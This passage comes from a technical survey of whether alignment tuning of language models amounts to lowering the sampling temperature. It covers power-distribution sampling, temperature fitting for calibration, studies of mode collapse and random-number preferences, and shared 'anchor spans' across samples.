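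The experiments compared the fine-tuned model with the original model and with one trained by a rival method, but not with a copy that had the same extra training without the weights, so the extra training may account for some of the gain. Fine-tuning also did not improve scores on MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human text. The large model scored 0.76 with no sharpening, 0.57 at an ordinary temperature of 0.8 and 0.41 at a whole-text temperature of 0.9.

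### Few likely futures or many unlikely ones

Karan and Du explain the difference by looking at the choice of a single token. Each candidate for the next token is the start of many possible texts. Low-temperature sampling adds up the probabilities of all those texts and raises the total to the power k. The power distribution raises the probability of each text to the power k before adding. They state in Proposition 1 that the two procedures therefore give different next-token probabilities and different distributions over whole texts.

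The order of adding probabilities and raising them to a power matters because the power shrinks small probabilities by a larger factor than large ones. A token whose probability is divided among many futures loses most of its weight if each future's probability is raised to the power separately, but loses nothing extra if they are added first. This leads to Karan and Du's Observation 1, that the power distribution favours tokens with a few likely futures, while low-temperature sampling favours tokens with many unlikely ones.

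Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in another paper titled *Reasoning with Sampling*, reduce this to two branches. The base model begins with token b R times as often as with token a. Token a has one possible completion, and token b has N equally likely ones. In low-temperature sampling, the choice of first token does not depend on the completions, so the odds of b against a become R^k. Under the base model, each text that begins with b has R/N times the probability of the text that begins with a. The power distribution raises this ratio to the power k, and adding up the N texts gives odds of N · (R/N)^k = R^k · N^(1−k).

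For example, suppose a user asks for a novel to read. The base model begins with "Sorry" 40 per cent of the time and always continues with the same stock apology. The other 60 per cent of the time, it begins with "Try" and names one of ten novels, all equally likely. R is 1.5 and N is 10. With k = 2, the odds in favour of "Try" are 2.25 under low-temperature sampling and 0.225 under the power distribution.

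| | base model | T = 0.5 for each token | whole texts squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| the apology | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| any recommendation | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| one particular recommendation | 0.06 | 0.069 | 0.018 |
| entropy of whole texts | 2.05 | 2.21 | 0.90 |

The two methods push the model in opposite directions. Karan and Du prove that this happens whenever R lies between 1 and N^(1−1/k). With ten novels, the upper limit is about 3.2 for k = 2 and about 5.6 for k = 4. Zhou and colleagues prove that the disagreement can be almost total, even in texts of two tokens. For example, if R = 10, N = 10,000 and k = 2, low-temperature sampling chooses *a* about 1 per cent of the time, while the power distribution chooses it about 99 per cent of the time.

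At a temperature of zero, the ordinary method always begins with "Try" and ends on a novel that had a probability of 0.06, even though the apology is the most likely single text, at 0.40. The power distribution converges on the apology as k grows. Which result is better depends on the task. Karan and Du argue that preferring tokens with few but likely continuations helps with reasoning, where one plausible but wrong step can commit the model to a muddled solution. When the user asks for a novel, the same preference replaces ten useful recommendations with an unhelpful apology.

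### When cooling makes texts more varied

In the last row of the table, lowering the ordinary temperature from 1 to 0.5 raised the entropy of whole texts from 2.05 to 2.21. The first token became more predictable, but the model entered the branch with ten endings more often, which added more uncertainty than the first token lost. The power distribution cannot raise the entropy of whole texts, because it treats each text as a single outcome, and raising the probabilities of single outcomes to a power above 1 never increases their entropy.

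In Mattei and Loureiro's two-token model, lowering the temperature can raise entropy even though there are no exact ties and neither branch has many more endings than the other. Each token is either 0 or 1. The first is 1 with probability 0.51. The second is 1 with probability 0.51 after a 1, but only 0.01 after a 0. The entropy of the pair is 1.074 at T = 1 and falls to 1.052 at about T = 0.57. It then climbs to 1.077 at about T = 0.1 before falling towards zero. Entropy rises over the middle range because cooling makes an initial 1 more likely, and the second token is then close to a coin toss.

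The rise in this model is only about 2 per cent, and Mattei and Loureiro leave open how often anything similar happens in real language models. The result still affects how to interpret entropy measurements, because even with an exact token-level match (version 2 of the claim), the aligned model's whole answers could have more entropy than the base model's. The two models will also differ in how often they reach uncertain contexts.

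### The factor that links the two distributions

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, derived an exact correction that turns low-temperature sampling into sampling from the power distribution. Take any text that begins with a given prefix followed by token v. Its probability is the probability of the prefix, times the probability of v after it, times the probability of the completion. Raise all three to the power k and add up over completions. The prefix is the same for every candidate token, so it cancels, which leaves

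weight of v = p(v | prefix)^k · ζ(v)

where ζ(v) is the sum of p(completion | prefix, v)^k over all completions. The part before ζ is the weight that low-temperature sampling uses. ζ is 1 if only one completion is possible and gets smaller as the completions become more varied. For "Sorry" it is 1, and for "Try" it is 10 × 0.1², or 0.1, which is exactly the factor that separates odds of 2.25 from odds of 0.225. At the last token of a text no completion remains, ζ is 1 for every candidate, and the two methods agree.

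Tomihari and Sato express the same factor through the Rényi entropy, a relative of Shannon entropy that gives more weight to the likely outcomes. The Rényi entropy of order k of the completions after v is

H_k(v) = log ζ(v) / (1 − k)

and for N equally likely completions it equals log N. Switching from low-temperature sampling to the power distribution multiplies the odds of b against a by exp[(1 − k)(H_k(b) − H_k(a))]. The formula covers any two tokens in any context, so it extends the two-branch example to completions of unequal probability. It also implies that no adjustment based only on next-token probabilities can reproduce the power distribution, because two tokens with the same probability can have very different futures.

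Ji and colleagues illustrate the correction with a model adding 2 and 2. The model starts with a plan 40 per cent of the time and a guess 60 per cent of the time. A plan leads to the right answer 95 per cent of the time and a guess 55 per cent of the time. With k = 4, low-temperature sampling starts with a guess 83.5 per cent of the time. The power distribution starts with a plan about 55 per cent of the time, because the answer after a plan is nearly certain. The share of right answers rises from 71 per cent in the base model to 74 per cent with low-temperature sampling and 86 per cent with the power distribution. The formula for ζ contains only probabilities, so ζ would be just as large if planning led to the wrong answer 95 per cent of the time, although Ji and colleagues describe it as reflecting the quality of what follows.

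Computing ζ exactly would require summing over far too many completions. However, ζ(v) equals the average of p(completion)^(k−1) over completions that the model generates after v, so a program can estimate it by sampling a few. In their experiments, Ji and colleagues considered the eight most likely candidates at each step, generated eight trial continuations for each, and corrected for the bias from using so few samples.

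### Sampling from the power distribution by revision

Karan and Du use a different method, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which physicists developed in the 1950s. It avoids the unknown constant Z by only ever comparing two texts. The program first writes a draft. It then picks a random position, keeps everything before it and writes a new ending. Finally it decides whether to keep the old text x or accept the new text x′, which it does with probability

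min{ 1, [p(x′) / p(x)]^k · q(x | x′) / q(x′ | x) }

Here q(x′ | x) is the probability that the revision step turns x into x′. Z cancels in the first ratio, and the model can compute p(x) and p(x′) directly. The second ratio corrects for the revision step proposing some texts more often than others. Under mild conditions, the program's texts after many revisions follow the power distribution.

Karan and Du's program writes the new endings by low-temperature sampling at T = 1/k. Substituting the formula for low-temperature sampling into q makes nearly everything cancel, and the acceptance probability becomes

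min{ 1, (product of Z_t for x′) / (product of Z_t for x) }

The accept-or-reject step therefore corrects for the constants that make the two distributions differ. In the example with the novels, suppose every revision starts from the first word. The product of constants for the apology is ten times that for a recommendation, so a proposal to replace a recommendation with the apology is always accepted, while the reverse is accepted one time in ten. Low-temperature sampling proposes recommendations 2.25 times as often as the apology, so the odds of a recommendation against the apology settle at 2.25 × 0.1 = 0.225, which matches the power distribution.

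A long text has too many possible versions to sample this way all at once, so the program extends the text in blocks of 192 tokens and makes ten revisions after each block. With k = 4 and answers of about 680 tokens, it generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Zhou and colleagues keep the algorithm but revise mainly from positions where next-token entropy has just jumped, because a randomly chosen position is seldom early enough to change a decision such as the choice of proof strategy. *Power-SMC* (2026) instead generates texts one token at a time and uses importance weights to correct for the difference in normalisation. All of these programs only approximate the power distribution in a limited number of steps. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) therefore distinguishes the ideal distribution from the sampler's error, which matters when interpreting benchmark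 results.

### What a failed match refutes

Suppose training only squared the base model's whole-text probabilities, as it could with a reward based on the model's own log-probabilities. In the example with the novels, the tuned model would begin with "Sorry" 82 per cent of the time, although the base model preferred "Try". No sampling temperature would make the base model prefer "Sorry", so an experimenter would find no match and would be wrong to conclude that tuning had done more than sharpen the model. The failed match refutes version 2, which concerns next-token probabilities, but does not show whether training sharpened whole texts.

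Raising the temperature again would not undo the change either. At T = 2, which would exactly reverse the effect of squaring each next-token distribution, the tuned model still apologises 68 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the base model. No ordinary temperature brings the figure below 50 per cent, and the entropy of whole texts never exceeds 1.84, compared with 2.05 for the base model. Version 4, the claim that raising the temperature recovers the base model's variety, therefore fails for a model that training has only sharpened. Version 3 can fail too. The GPT-2 models that Shih and colleagues trained towards a whole-text temperature moved off the curve that the original model traced at ordinary temperatures. These failures affect users whatever their cause, because the temperature setting in ordinary software works on tokens.

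If the whole answer is one token, the two kinds of sharpening are the same operation, so a reversal in such answers counts against both. This applies to Ansari's random numbers to the extent that the reply ends straight after the number, since the number is then effectively the whole text. For longer answers, experimenters can test whole-text sharpening without running any of the samplers, by computing the log-probabilities of complete answers to one prompt before and after the training stage. If training only sharpened whole texts, it multiplied the log-odds between any two answers by the same factor, k.

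## Fitting a single temperature to an aligned model

If tuning only rescales next-token logits, a single temperature should turn the base model's probabilities into the aligned model's on every question. In two experiments in 2022, researchers at Anthropic looked for such a temperature and found one that fitted well. These experiments are the best early evidence for the temperature explanation.

### Gender bias at a temperature of 0.6

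Bai and colleagues measured how strongly their models linked occupations with gender. They took a list of 76 occupations and 12 pairs of gendered terms, such as "husband" and "wife". For each term they computed the probability of each occupation as the ending of a sentence such as "For work, the wife is a". The bias score of an occupation O is

B_O = average over the 12 pairs of log[ P(O | female term) / P(O | male term) ]

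and a model's overall score is the average size of B_O, ignoring its sign, over the 76 occupations. The models trained with RLHF had higher scores and larger errors than the others. Their results closely resembled those of "context-distilled" models at a temperature of about 0.6.

Bai and colleagues' "rough, heuristic explanation" is that RLHF lowers entropy, so the model behaves somewhat like an ordinary language model at a temperature below 1, and both the score and its error grow roughly as 1/T. Lowering the temperature multiplies every log-probability by 1/T and subtracts a normalising constant, which is the same for all occupations after a given term. If "nurse" is twice as likely after "woman" as after "man", the log-ratio is 0.69. At T = 0.6 it becomes 1.16, ignoring the constants. Bai and colleagues also expected the effective temperature to fall as RLHF continues, which would explain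 why their larger models, trained for longer, looked more biased.

Reward alone does not easily explain the higher scores. A reward that ignored gender would add the same amount to the log-probability of "nurse" after "woman" and after "man". The two additions would cancel, leaving the differences between occupations unchanged. The higher scores therefore suggest either sharpening or a reward that favoured the stereotyped pairings.

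Still, the result is far from an exact match. The overall score is an average, which some temperature can nearly always reproduce. The scores for individual occupations are a better test, and Bai and colleagues found a very strong correlation between the two kinds of model. But the scores would also correlate if training had left these associations alone and changed other things. The larger models assigned the 76 occupations only 2 to 8 per cent of their probability in total, and the score excludes the rest. Bai and colleagues had also reworded the test, because under their original prompt the RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as plain language models to complete the sentence with a gendered term.

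The comparison model was also context-distilled, meaning it was a base model lightly trained to act as if a prompt describing a helpful assistant always came first. The figure of 0.6 therefore describes the difference between an RLHF model and a model that already imitates an assistant. A comparison with the plain base model could give a different figure.

### Calibration at a temperature of 2.5

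A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, answers to which it assigns a probability of 80 per cent should be correct 80 per cent of the time. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and average the gaps. A model that is 90 per cent confident in every answer and right 70 per cent of the time has an error of 20 percentage points.

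In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt labelled the options with letters. In a brief side experiment, a model trained with the RLHF recipe of Bai and colleagues seemed very badly calibrated, but dividing its logits by 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. They noted that this agreed with the gender-bias result, and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could fix.

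Using one temperature for three evaluations is a stronger test than fitting one average, because a value that fit one set of questions could have failed on the others. If a temperature of 2.5 undoes the tuning, the tuning acted like a temperature of 1/2.5, or 0.4, which is lower than 0.6. The two figures need not agree, because Kadavath and colleagues started from base models with about twice as much pretraining.

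A more serious difficulty is that calibrating a tuned model does not necessarily recover the base model. Kadavath and colleagues judged the temperature by whether confidence matched accuracy. If tuning makes a model more accurate, it must be more confident than a calibrated base model once it is calibrated too. Two perfectly calibrated models can also favour different answers.

Multiple-choice questions are also easy to fit. With k options, k − 1 independent log-odds describe the model's probabilities, and temperature scales them all by the same factor. For a single two-option question, some temperature turns one model's probabilities into the other's exactly, provided both models prefer the same option. With five options, that one factor must match four log-odds, and for the next token in ordinary text it must match tens of thousands. Calibration error is an even weaker test, because researchers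 usually compute it from the probability of the top answer alone.

### Whether one temperature works across tasks

He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, later applied the temperature of 2.5 to Meta's Llama-2-Chat 70B on tasks that included logic puzzles and film reviews. They call a uniform temperature a strong baseline, but add that the best temperatures for different tasks "may vastly differ". They also used five examples to fit a separate temperature for each task, bringing the aligned model's probabilities close to those of its base. This was the only method they tried that improved calibration on every task. A single temperature per task therefore accounts for much of what tuning does to lettered options, but version 2 requires the same temperature for every task.

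Developers of calibration methods now mostly assume that the best temperature varies between datasets. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a temperature fitted on one dataset often does not transfer to another, and suggests that a given aligned model may have no universal temperature. Its alternative method gives every token its own temperature and also adds a separate constant to the token's logit. Tilting also adds constants to logits, which a temperature cannot do. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) argues that fitting a new temperature for each model and dataset is practical and takes little compute. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports a best temperature of 3.3 for Google's Gemma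 3 12B on 40,000 two-option questions about latitude. That figure comes from a different model, so it is not evidence against a constant temperature within one model.

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) measures the effect of sharing a temperature more directly, by comparing it with using a separate temperature for each question. For a Llama model, the average distance between the model's answer distributions and the true ones was 0.22 without adjustment, 0.17 with one temperature for all questions and 0.11 with the best temperature for each question. The shared temperature achieved less than half of the improvement that separate temperatures did. Because the target was the true distribution rather than a base model's, the result shows more about the limits of a single temperature than about the effect of tuning.

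*Speak vs. Know* (2026) found that the benefit of raising the temperature depended on the subject. The paper compares a model's answer probabilities at raised temperatures with a "balanced" distribution that weighs the model's behaviour against its knowledge. On a set of opinion questions, a few models, including Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, matched the balanced distribution at the highest temperatures. On questions about books, the same models stayed clearly below it at every temperature.

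Even a separate temperature for each question can fall short when the answers are open-ended. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* tested twelve models on prompts that ask for random draws from a stated distribution. With the best temperature for each prompt, chosen after seeing the results, ten of the models still produced draws further from the target distribution than their fine-tuned versions did.

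A single temperature also has to fit every position in an answer. He and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about the answer from uncertainty about its format, such as whether to begin with a letter or an explanation. They found that without worked examples in the prompt, base models seldom began with a letter, while aligned models usually did. Lowering the base model's temperature tends to make an unlikely opening even rarer, so the temperature that fits the choice between letters gives the wrong result for the token that determines whether the answer begins with a letter.

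He and colleagues then trained Llama-1 7B on a toy task of picking a given English word from four options. When they trained it only on the format, its calibration on general-knowledge questions stayed close to the base model's, but training it to choose the right letter made it overconfident on those questions too. This is some of the better evidence for a temperature-like effect, because the toy task taught the model nothing about general knowledge, yet training on it still sharpened the model's answers to general-knowledge questions.

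The effect also depends on the stage of tuning. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, tested versions of Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions after successive stages:

| | calibration error | after fitting one temperature |
|---|---|---|
| supervised tuning | 14.9 | 4.6 |
| then DPO | 25.1 | 5.4 |
| then reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 25.2 | 6.0 |

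After supervised tuning, DPO added the most to the error, and the last stage hardly changed it. The error left after fitting the temperature rose slightly at each stage, but in this model at least, further reinforcement learning did not cause the irreparable damage that Kadavath and colleagues warned of.

### When the two models prefer different answers

Luo, Wang and colleagues fitted these temperatures without an answer key, using the base model as the standard. They looked for the temperature that brought the aligned model closest to the base model, which is nearly a test of version 2. The straightforward method produced temperatures that were too high and made the aligned model underconfident, because of the questions on which the two models preferred different options.

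Suppose the aligned model gives option A 90 per cent and option B 10 per cent on every question. On some questions the base model gives A 70 per cent, and raising the aligned model's temperature to 2.6 reproduces this. On others the base model gives A only 30 per cent. No temperature can take A below 50 per cent, so the best temperature for these questions is infinite. If they make up a quarter of the total, the best shared temperature is 5.4, which is wrong for both kinds of question.

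Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *SupportCal* that, for a single question, a finite temperature is best exactly when the weighted average of the aligned model's logits is higher than their plain average. The weights are the base model's probabilities for each option. Luo, Wang and colleagues had stated a simpler rule, that the best temperature is infinite whenever the base model gives the aligned model's top option less than an equal share of the probability. This rule is right for two options but can fail for three. With logits of 10, 9 and 0 and base probabilities of 0.30, 0.69 and 0.01, the weighted average is 9.2 and the plain average is 6.3, so a finite temperature is best even though the top option has a base probability below one third.

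Luo, Wang and colleagues fitted the temperature only on questions where the two models agree. With a separate temperature for each of 57 subjects, this cut the average calibration error of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 23.7 to 8.6 points, slightly better than fitting to a small set of correct answers. Luo, Lin and colleagues also used the other questions, with lower weights, and got better results still. On medical exam questions, a single temperature cut the error of Gemma 3 4B from 50.4 to 2.9 points.

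These improvements in calibration are impressive, but tuning did more than lower the temperature. Luo, Lin and colleagues also counted how often the base and aligned models chose different options. In the median pair, they disagreed on 28.9 per cent of the medical questions and 46.7 per cent of a set of mathematics questions. Changing the temperature cannot change which option a model ranks first, so even one disagreement rules out an exact match. Some of these questions were probably near-ties in which a small shift was enough to change the order, so the count overstates how far apart the models are. Calibration error could not have revealed the disagreements, because it does not record which answer the base model preferred.

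### Entropy and the fit to human text

Multiple-choice tests cover only one token, whereas Cao and colleagues compared alignment tuning with temperature over long passages, using a different notion of calibration. A model's log loss is the average of −log p over human-written text, where p is the probability the model gives to that text. The model is "entropy calibrated" if the entropy of the text it generates equals this log loss.

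Models continued the openings of Wikipedia passages, stories and programming solutions, writing up to 1,024 tokens. A single plot of calibration error against log loss showed each base model at temperatures of 1, 0.95, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, together with its instruction-tuned version. Lowering the temperature and tuning both moved models towards lower entropy and higher log loss. About the same temperature calibrated small and large base models, but tuning changed the larger Qwen2.5 models more than the smaller ones. That pattern did not hold in every model family.

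A single temperature has to reproduce both the entropy and the log loss of the tuned model, which is a stricter test than fitting one average. Version 2 allows each model its own temperature, so differences between model sizes do not count against it. It would be refuted if a tuned model fell off the curve its base model traces as temperature varies, but a tuned model on the curve would match the base model only in these two averages.

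The plot can also be used to test whole-text sharpening. Cao and colleagues cite a proof that applying a temperature to whole texts can calibrate a model's entropy without raising its log loss. As long as entropy exceeds log loss, increasing the power k lowers the log loss. So if a tuned model's entropy still exceeds its log loss, but it fits human text worse than its base model does, it cannot be a power distribution of that base. The largest tuned models had too little entropy for this test, so it applies to smaller ones.

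### Equal entropy with a different order of tokens

Matching two models' entropy removes any difference in sharpness, so any difference that remains needs another explanation. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) uses this control for reasoning models. In *Beyond Distribution Matching*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) apply it to supervised tuning and check the order of the tokens.

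Researchers fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-4B-Base on chat data in several ways. Ordinary fine-tuning only raises the probability of each token in the example answers. LP-SFT also keeps the relative probabilities of the ten most likely alternatives to that token close to those in the base model. Their own method, SRP-SFT, instead penalises the model when the gaps between those alternatives shrink, but lets the gaps grow. SRP-SFT produced the sharpest model, so they lowered the temperature of the other two until all three had the same average entropy on held-out text.

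| | ordinary | LP-SFT | SRP-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| entropy before matching | 0.906 | 0.938 | 0.802 |
| temperature that matches SRP-SFT | 0.925 | 0.910 | 1 |
| MATH-500 score before matching (%) | 28.0 | 49.6 | 54.6 |
| MATH-500 score after matching (%) | 29.0 | 52.0 | 54.6 |
| base-model orderings reversed (%) | 15.4 | 7.4 | 5.7 |

On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, matching the models' entropy closed 48 per cent of the gap between LP-SFT and SRP-SFT, but only about 4 per cent of the gap between ordinary fine-tuning and SRP-SFT. The last row counts pairs of alternative tokens ranked in a different order than in the base model. Lowering the temperature does not change these counts, so the three models still rank tokens differently when their entropy is equal.

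Wang, Zhao and colleagues also compared each tuned model with the base model on identical text. Under version 2, the log-odds between any two tokens in the tuned model would be a fixed multiple, 1/τ, of their log-odds in the base model. They checked 9.9 million pairs of alternative tokens. After ordinary fine-tuning, the best single multiplier fitted poorly, with an R² of 0.36, where 1 would be a perfect fit. R² was 0.83 for LP-SFT and 0.90 for SRP-SFT, both of which train the model to preserve some of the base model's preferences. The average multiple after ordinary fine-tuning was 0.94, which corresponds to a slightly higher temperature among the alternatives. The pairs leave out the token that actually came next, whose probability training raises directly, and the models had no preference tuning. Still, for the supervised stage of this small model, no single temperature fits across the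 many positions and tokens measured.

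## Inspecting the predictions and samples of aligned models

A fitted temperature summarizes a model in one number, and the fit can look good even when the base and aligned models prefer different answers. Some researchers have instead examined individual token probabilities, or many samples from one prompt. If tuning only lowered the temperature, the aligned model would rank next tokens in the same order as the base model in every context, but favor the top tokens more strongly.

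### Stock answers and favourite numbers

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, published in November 2022 by the pseudonymous Janus, who did the work at the AI company Conjecture, is the best-known informal study. It compared davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, a tuned OpenAI model. When asked "Are bugs real?" at T = 1, davinci gave widely varying answers, while text-davinci-002 kept replying that there is no one answer to the question. At many steps, the tuned model gave one token a probability above 99 per cent.

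Janus first suspected overfitting: training might have taught the model a cautious reply to controversial questions, which it then applied to a question about insects. But the tuned model was just as repetitive on a mock forum story told by a lawyer whom a chatbot had hired, a kind of text that the instruction data probably didn't contain. In sample after sample, the narrator walked out soon after the story began.

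The random-number trials bear more directly on temperature. Asked for an integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. The two models' rankings of the numbers looked uncorrelated, although 42 was often the tuned model's top choice under other prompts. A model that imitates a person might reasonably choose unevenly, so Janus also tried prompts in which someone reports the roll of a fair die. The tuned model still favoured one result, usually the highest number on the die.

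Rescaling logits cannot change how the numbers rank by probability, so these preferences are evidence against an exact match (version 2 of the claim). The result on one prompt was also evidence against version 1, the claim that tuning lowers entropy. When the text imitated a Python programming session, the tuned model's distribution over numbers was closer to uniform than davinci's, and a temperature below 1 never flattens a distribution.

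### Raising the temperature to 1.4 and 1.9

Some readers asked Janus whether this was "just an effective temperature decrease". Janus expected that it was not, because changing one setting could undo only a very simple change. Janus then tested the idea on the question about bugs.

At T = 1.4 the answers hardly changed. This is weak evidence, because a strongly sharpened model would behave similarly. For example, if one token has 99 per cent of the probability and another has the rest, sampling at T = 1.4 lowers the first token's probability only to 96 per cent.

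At T = 1.9 the samples soon turned into nonsense, but they stayed close to the stock answer until the first nonsensical token. This result is harder to reconcile with an exact equivalence between tuning and lowering the temperature. If the tuned model were the base model at temperature τ, sampling it at 1.9 would be the same as sampling the base model at 1.9τ. Base models do not normally produce nonsense at a temperature of 1, so 1.9τ would have to be well above 1, and τ above 0.53. Such a small reduction in temperature could hardly make the model almost certain of answers that had varied widely before tuning.

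Janus concluded that the gap in probability between the top token and the rest was wider than lowering the base model's temperature could make it. Raising the aligned model's temperature therefore flattens the rest of the distribution before the model stops giving its stock answer. Most of the next most likely tokens were still sensible words, even when their probabilities had fallen almost to zero. Removing the top token would not always fix this, though, because sometimes only one token is right, such as the second half of a word.

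### Attractors

Janus also edited the stock answer and let text-davinci-002 continue from the edit at T = 0. After a one-word change in the first sentence, the model wrote a few words that fitted the change and then returned to almost the same ending. After Janus rewrote part of the second sentence to mock people who believe in bugs, the model still repeated the original last sentence word for word. After a few other edits, it did not return to the usual ending. Janus called the recurring endings "attractors" and found no equivalent in the base model, even at low temperatures.

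This test doesn't require guessing the effective temperature. At T = 0 only the top-ranked token matters, and rescaling never changes which token that is. If tuning were exactly equivalent to lowering the temperature, the base and tuned models would therefore continue every edited answer identically at T = 0, including any attractors. Sharpening the distribution over whole texts, rather than over each token, could create attractors that the base model lacks, because it favours tokens that lead to a few likely continuations.

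Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, provided the essay's most extreme example of an attractor. His team had accidentally overtrained a model on a reward for positive sentiment. Whatever story the model began with, it ended up describing a wedding party, and at least once it did so by breaking off one story and starting another.

All of this evidence is informal. Janus picked prompts because their results were striking, did not count how often attractors appeared, and could study text-davinci-002 only through OpenAI's interface. Davinci was also the wrong comparison, because text-davinci-002 was probably tuned from a later model, code-davinci-002. However, code-davinci-002's number preferences resembled davinci's and also looked uncorrelated with those of the tuned model.

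After publication, Janus added a correction saying that OpenAI had probably trained text-davinci-002 with a "similar but slightly different" method based on the same human feedback, rather than with RLHF. The observations still describe a tuned model, but they are not evidence about reinforcement learning.

### Replies from Christiano and Conjecture

Christiano replied to the essay with a version of the temperature explanation. He suggested that much of what a model learns in fine-tuning is to give its T = 0 answer wherever possible, because that answer is the most likely to be right. Scaling up all the logits would have the same effect on unfamiliar prompts, so the lawyer's story would need no special explanation. He acknowledged that tuning does something slightly more sophisticated, since it avoids some faults of sampling at T = 0.

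He also pointed out that developers want some of this determinism. If a model assigns a statement an 80 per cent chance of being true, it should answer "probably" every time, rather than "yes" 80 per cent of the time and "no" the rest. Rescaling cannot produce that change unless "probably" was already the most likely reply. His suggestion also does not fit the numbers well, because moving probability onto davinci's most likely number would have produced 42 rather than 97.

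*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a March 2023 follow-up by other researchers at Conjecture, repeated the number test on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and the collapse onto 97 did not occur. Across four prompts, the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy, and the RLHF model sometimes had more. However, two of the four prompts imitated computer terminals, where Janus had also found little collapse. The researchers had first reported that the base model had the lowest entropy on a further prompt, but that result came from davinci. When they switched to code-davinci-002, the base model no longer clearly had the lowest entropy on any prompt.

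They also gave davinci the lawyer's story at T = 0.3. The narrator left in six of ten completions, and three others got stuck repeating themselves. A base model at low temperature thus reproduced one of the oddest examples in the original essay, which is some evidence for the temperature explanation.

The authors later noted that OpenAI's GPT-4 report did show lower entropy after RLHF. A commenter made the more basic objection that next-token entropy can miss the kind of collapse readers notice. For example, a model may have many ways to word each sentence and still end every story with a wedding. Detecting this requires comparing whole samples.

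### Random numbers in open models

Open models let researchers compare a tuned model with its actual base. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked Llama 3.1 and four tuned versions of it for random integers from 0 to 10, and collected 1,500 valid answers from each. The tuned models strongly favoured 7. The base model also produced 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, so here tuning seems to have exaggerated an existing preference, as Christiano suggested.

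West and Potts then raised the temperature of the 8-billion-parameter tuned models until their next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's. If tuning were equivalent to lowering the temperature, the tuned models' numbers would then have been at least as evenly spread as the base model's. They were less even in every tuned model, because much of the added randomness went to tokens that were not valid answers. Therefore, even when tuning leaves the most likely answer unchanged, it may have done more than rescale the rest of the distribution.

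Ansari, who found that the favourite changed in most pairs, also looked for habits that the models share. For numbers up to 30, the typical base model chose 1 about a third as often as an average number between the endpoints, and the typical tuned model almost never chose it. Ansari describes this as sharpening. Base models gave 10 and 20 slightly more than an even share, while tuned models gave them 6 per cent of an even share, and Ansari concludes that tuning installed an avoidance of round numbers. This second finding is weaker evidence against the temperature explanation than it looks, because only one of the 16 base models had 10 or 20 as its favourite. Lowering the temperature takes probability away from nearly everything except the favourites, so it would probably have made most base models avoid these numbers too.

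Newer models still give some answers much more often than others. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered 73 in 11 per cent of its replies when asked for an integer from 1 to 100, and 41 of the 100 numbers never appeared.

### Passages shared across samples

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) has the most thorough comparison of whole samples. The researchers drew 100 answers to each of 80 short prompts, such as a request to explain the differences between Python and JavaScript, from base models and from versions tuned with RLHF. They lined up the answers using MAFFT, a program biologists use to find matching stretches in DNA and proteins. It can match two passages even when one answer has extra words in between.

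Answers from the tuned models shared long passages word for word and in the same order. Li and colleagues call these passages "anchor spans" if they are at least 30 characters long and occur at the same aligned position in at least a fifth of the answers. On average, the most common run of ten tokens appeared in 60 per cent of a tuned model's answers to a prompt. Overlap was greatest at the beginning and end, so answers that diverged in the middle came together again, much like Janus's edited completions. In the plotted examples, the base model had no anchor spans.

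Shared passages alone would not count against the temperature explanation, because any model repeats itself at a low enough temperature. Li and colleagues therefore adjusted the sampling so that short word sequences were about equally varied in both kinds of model. They used nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, here 0.7 for the base models and 0.9 for the tuned ones. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, 49 per cent of the four-token sequences in the base model's answers were then unique, compared with 44 per cent for the tuned model. The base model's answers still had no common skeleton, while the tuned model's answers combined fixed passages with varied text between them.

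A uniform rescaling is unlikely to produce this pattern, but the experiment does not rule it out. Lowering the temperature differs from cutting off the tail because it also widens the gaps among the remaining tokens. At a lower temperature, a base model might produce fixed phrases where its predictions were already fairly concentrated and stay varied elsewhere.

Two other measurements by Li and colleagues are more decisive. They first counted how many tokens had a probability above 10⁻⁸ at each step. When the models read their own output, the count was much lower for the tuned models than for the base models, but on human-written text it was slightly higher. Lowering the temperature would make unlikely tokens even less likely in both kinds of text, so it cannot explain the higher count on human-written text. The tuned models had become much more certain about their own answers, but not about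 text in general.

The second measurement tests the order of tokens. In the Shannon game, a model guesses the next word by going down its ranking until it reaches the right one, and the score is the number of wrong guesses. Changing the temperature doesn't change the ranking, so it doesn't affect the score. On the last words of narrative passages, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model needed 7.6 wrong guesses on average and its chat version 10.0. For the 70-billion-parameter models, the figures were 6.2 and 8.6. Tuning had changed the rankings and made them worse for this kind of text.

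### The branching factor

The branching factor measures narrowing over a whole answer. Yang, Li and Holtzman, who proposed it in *LLM Probability Concentration*, define it as

B = exp(H / N)

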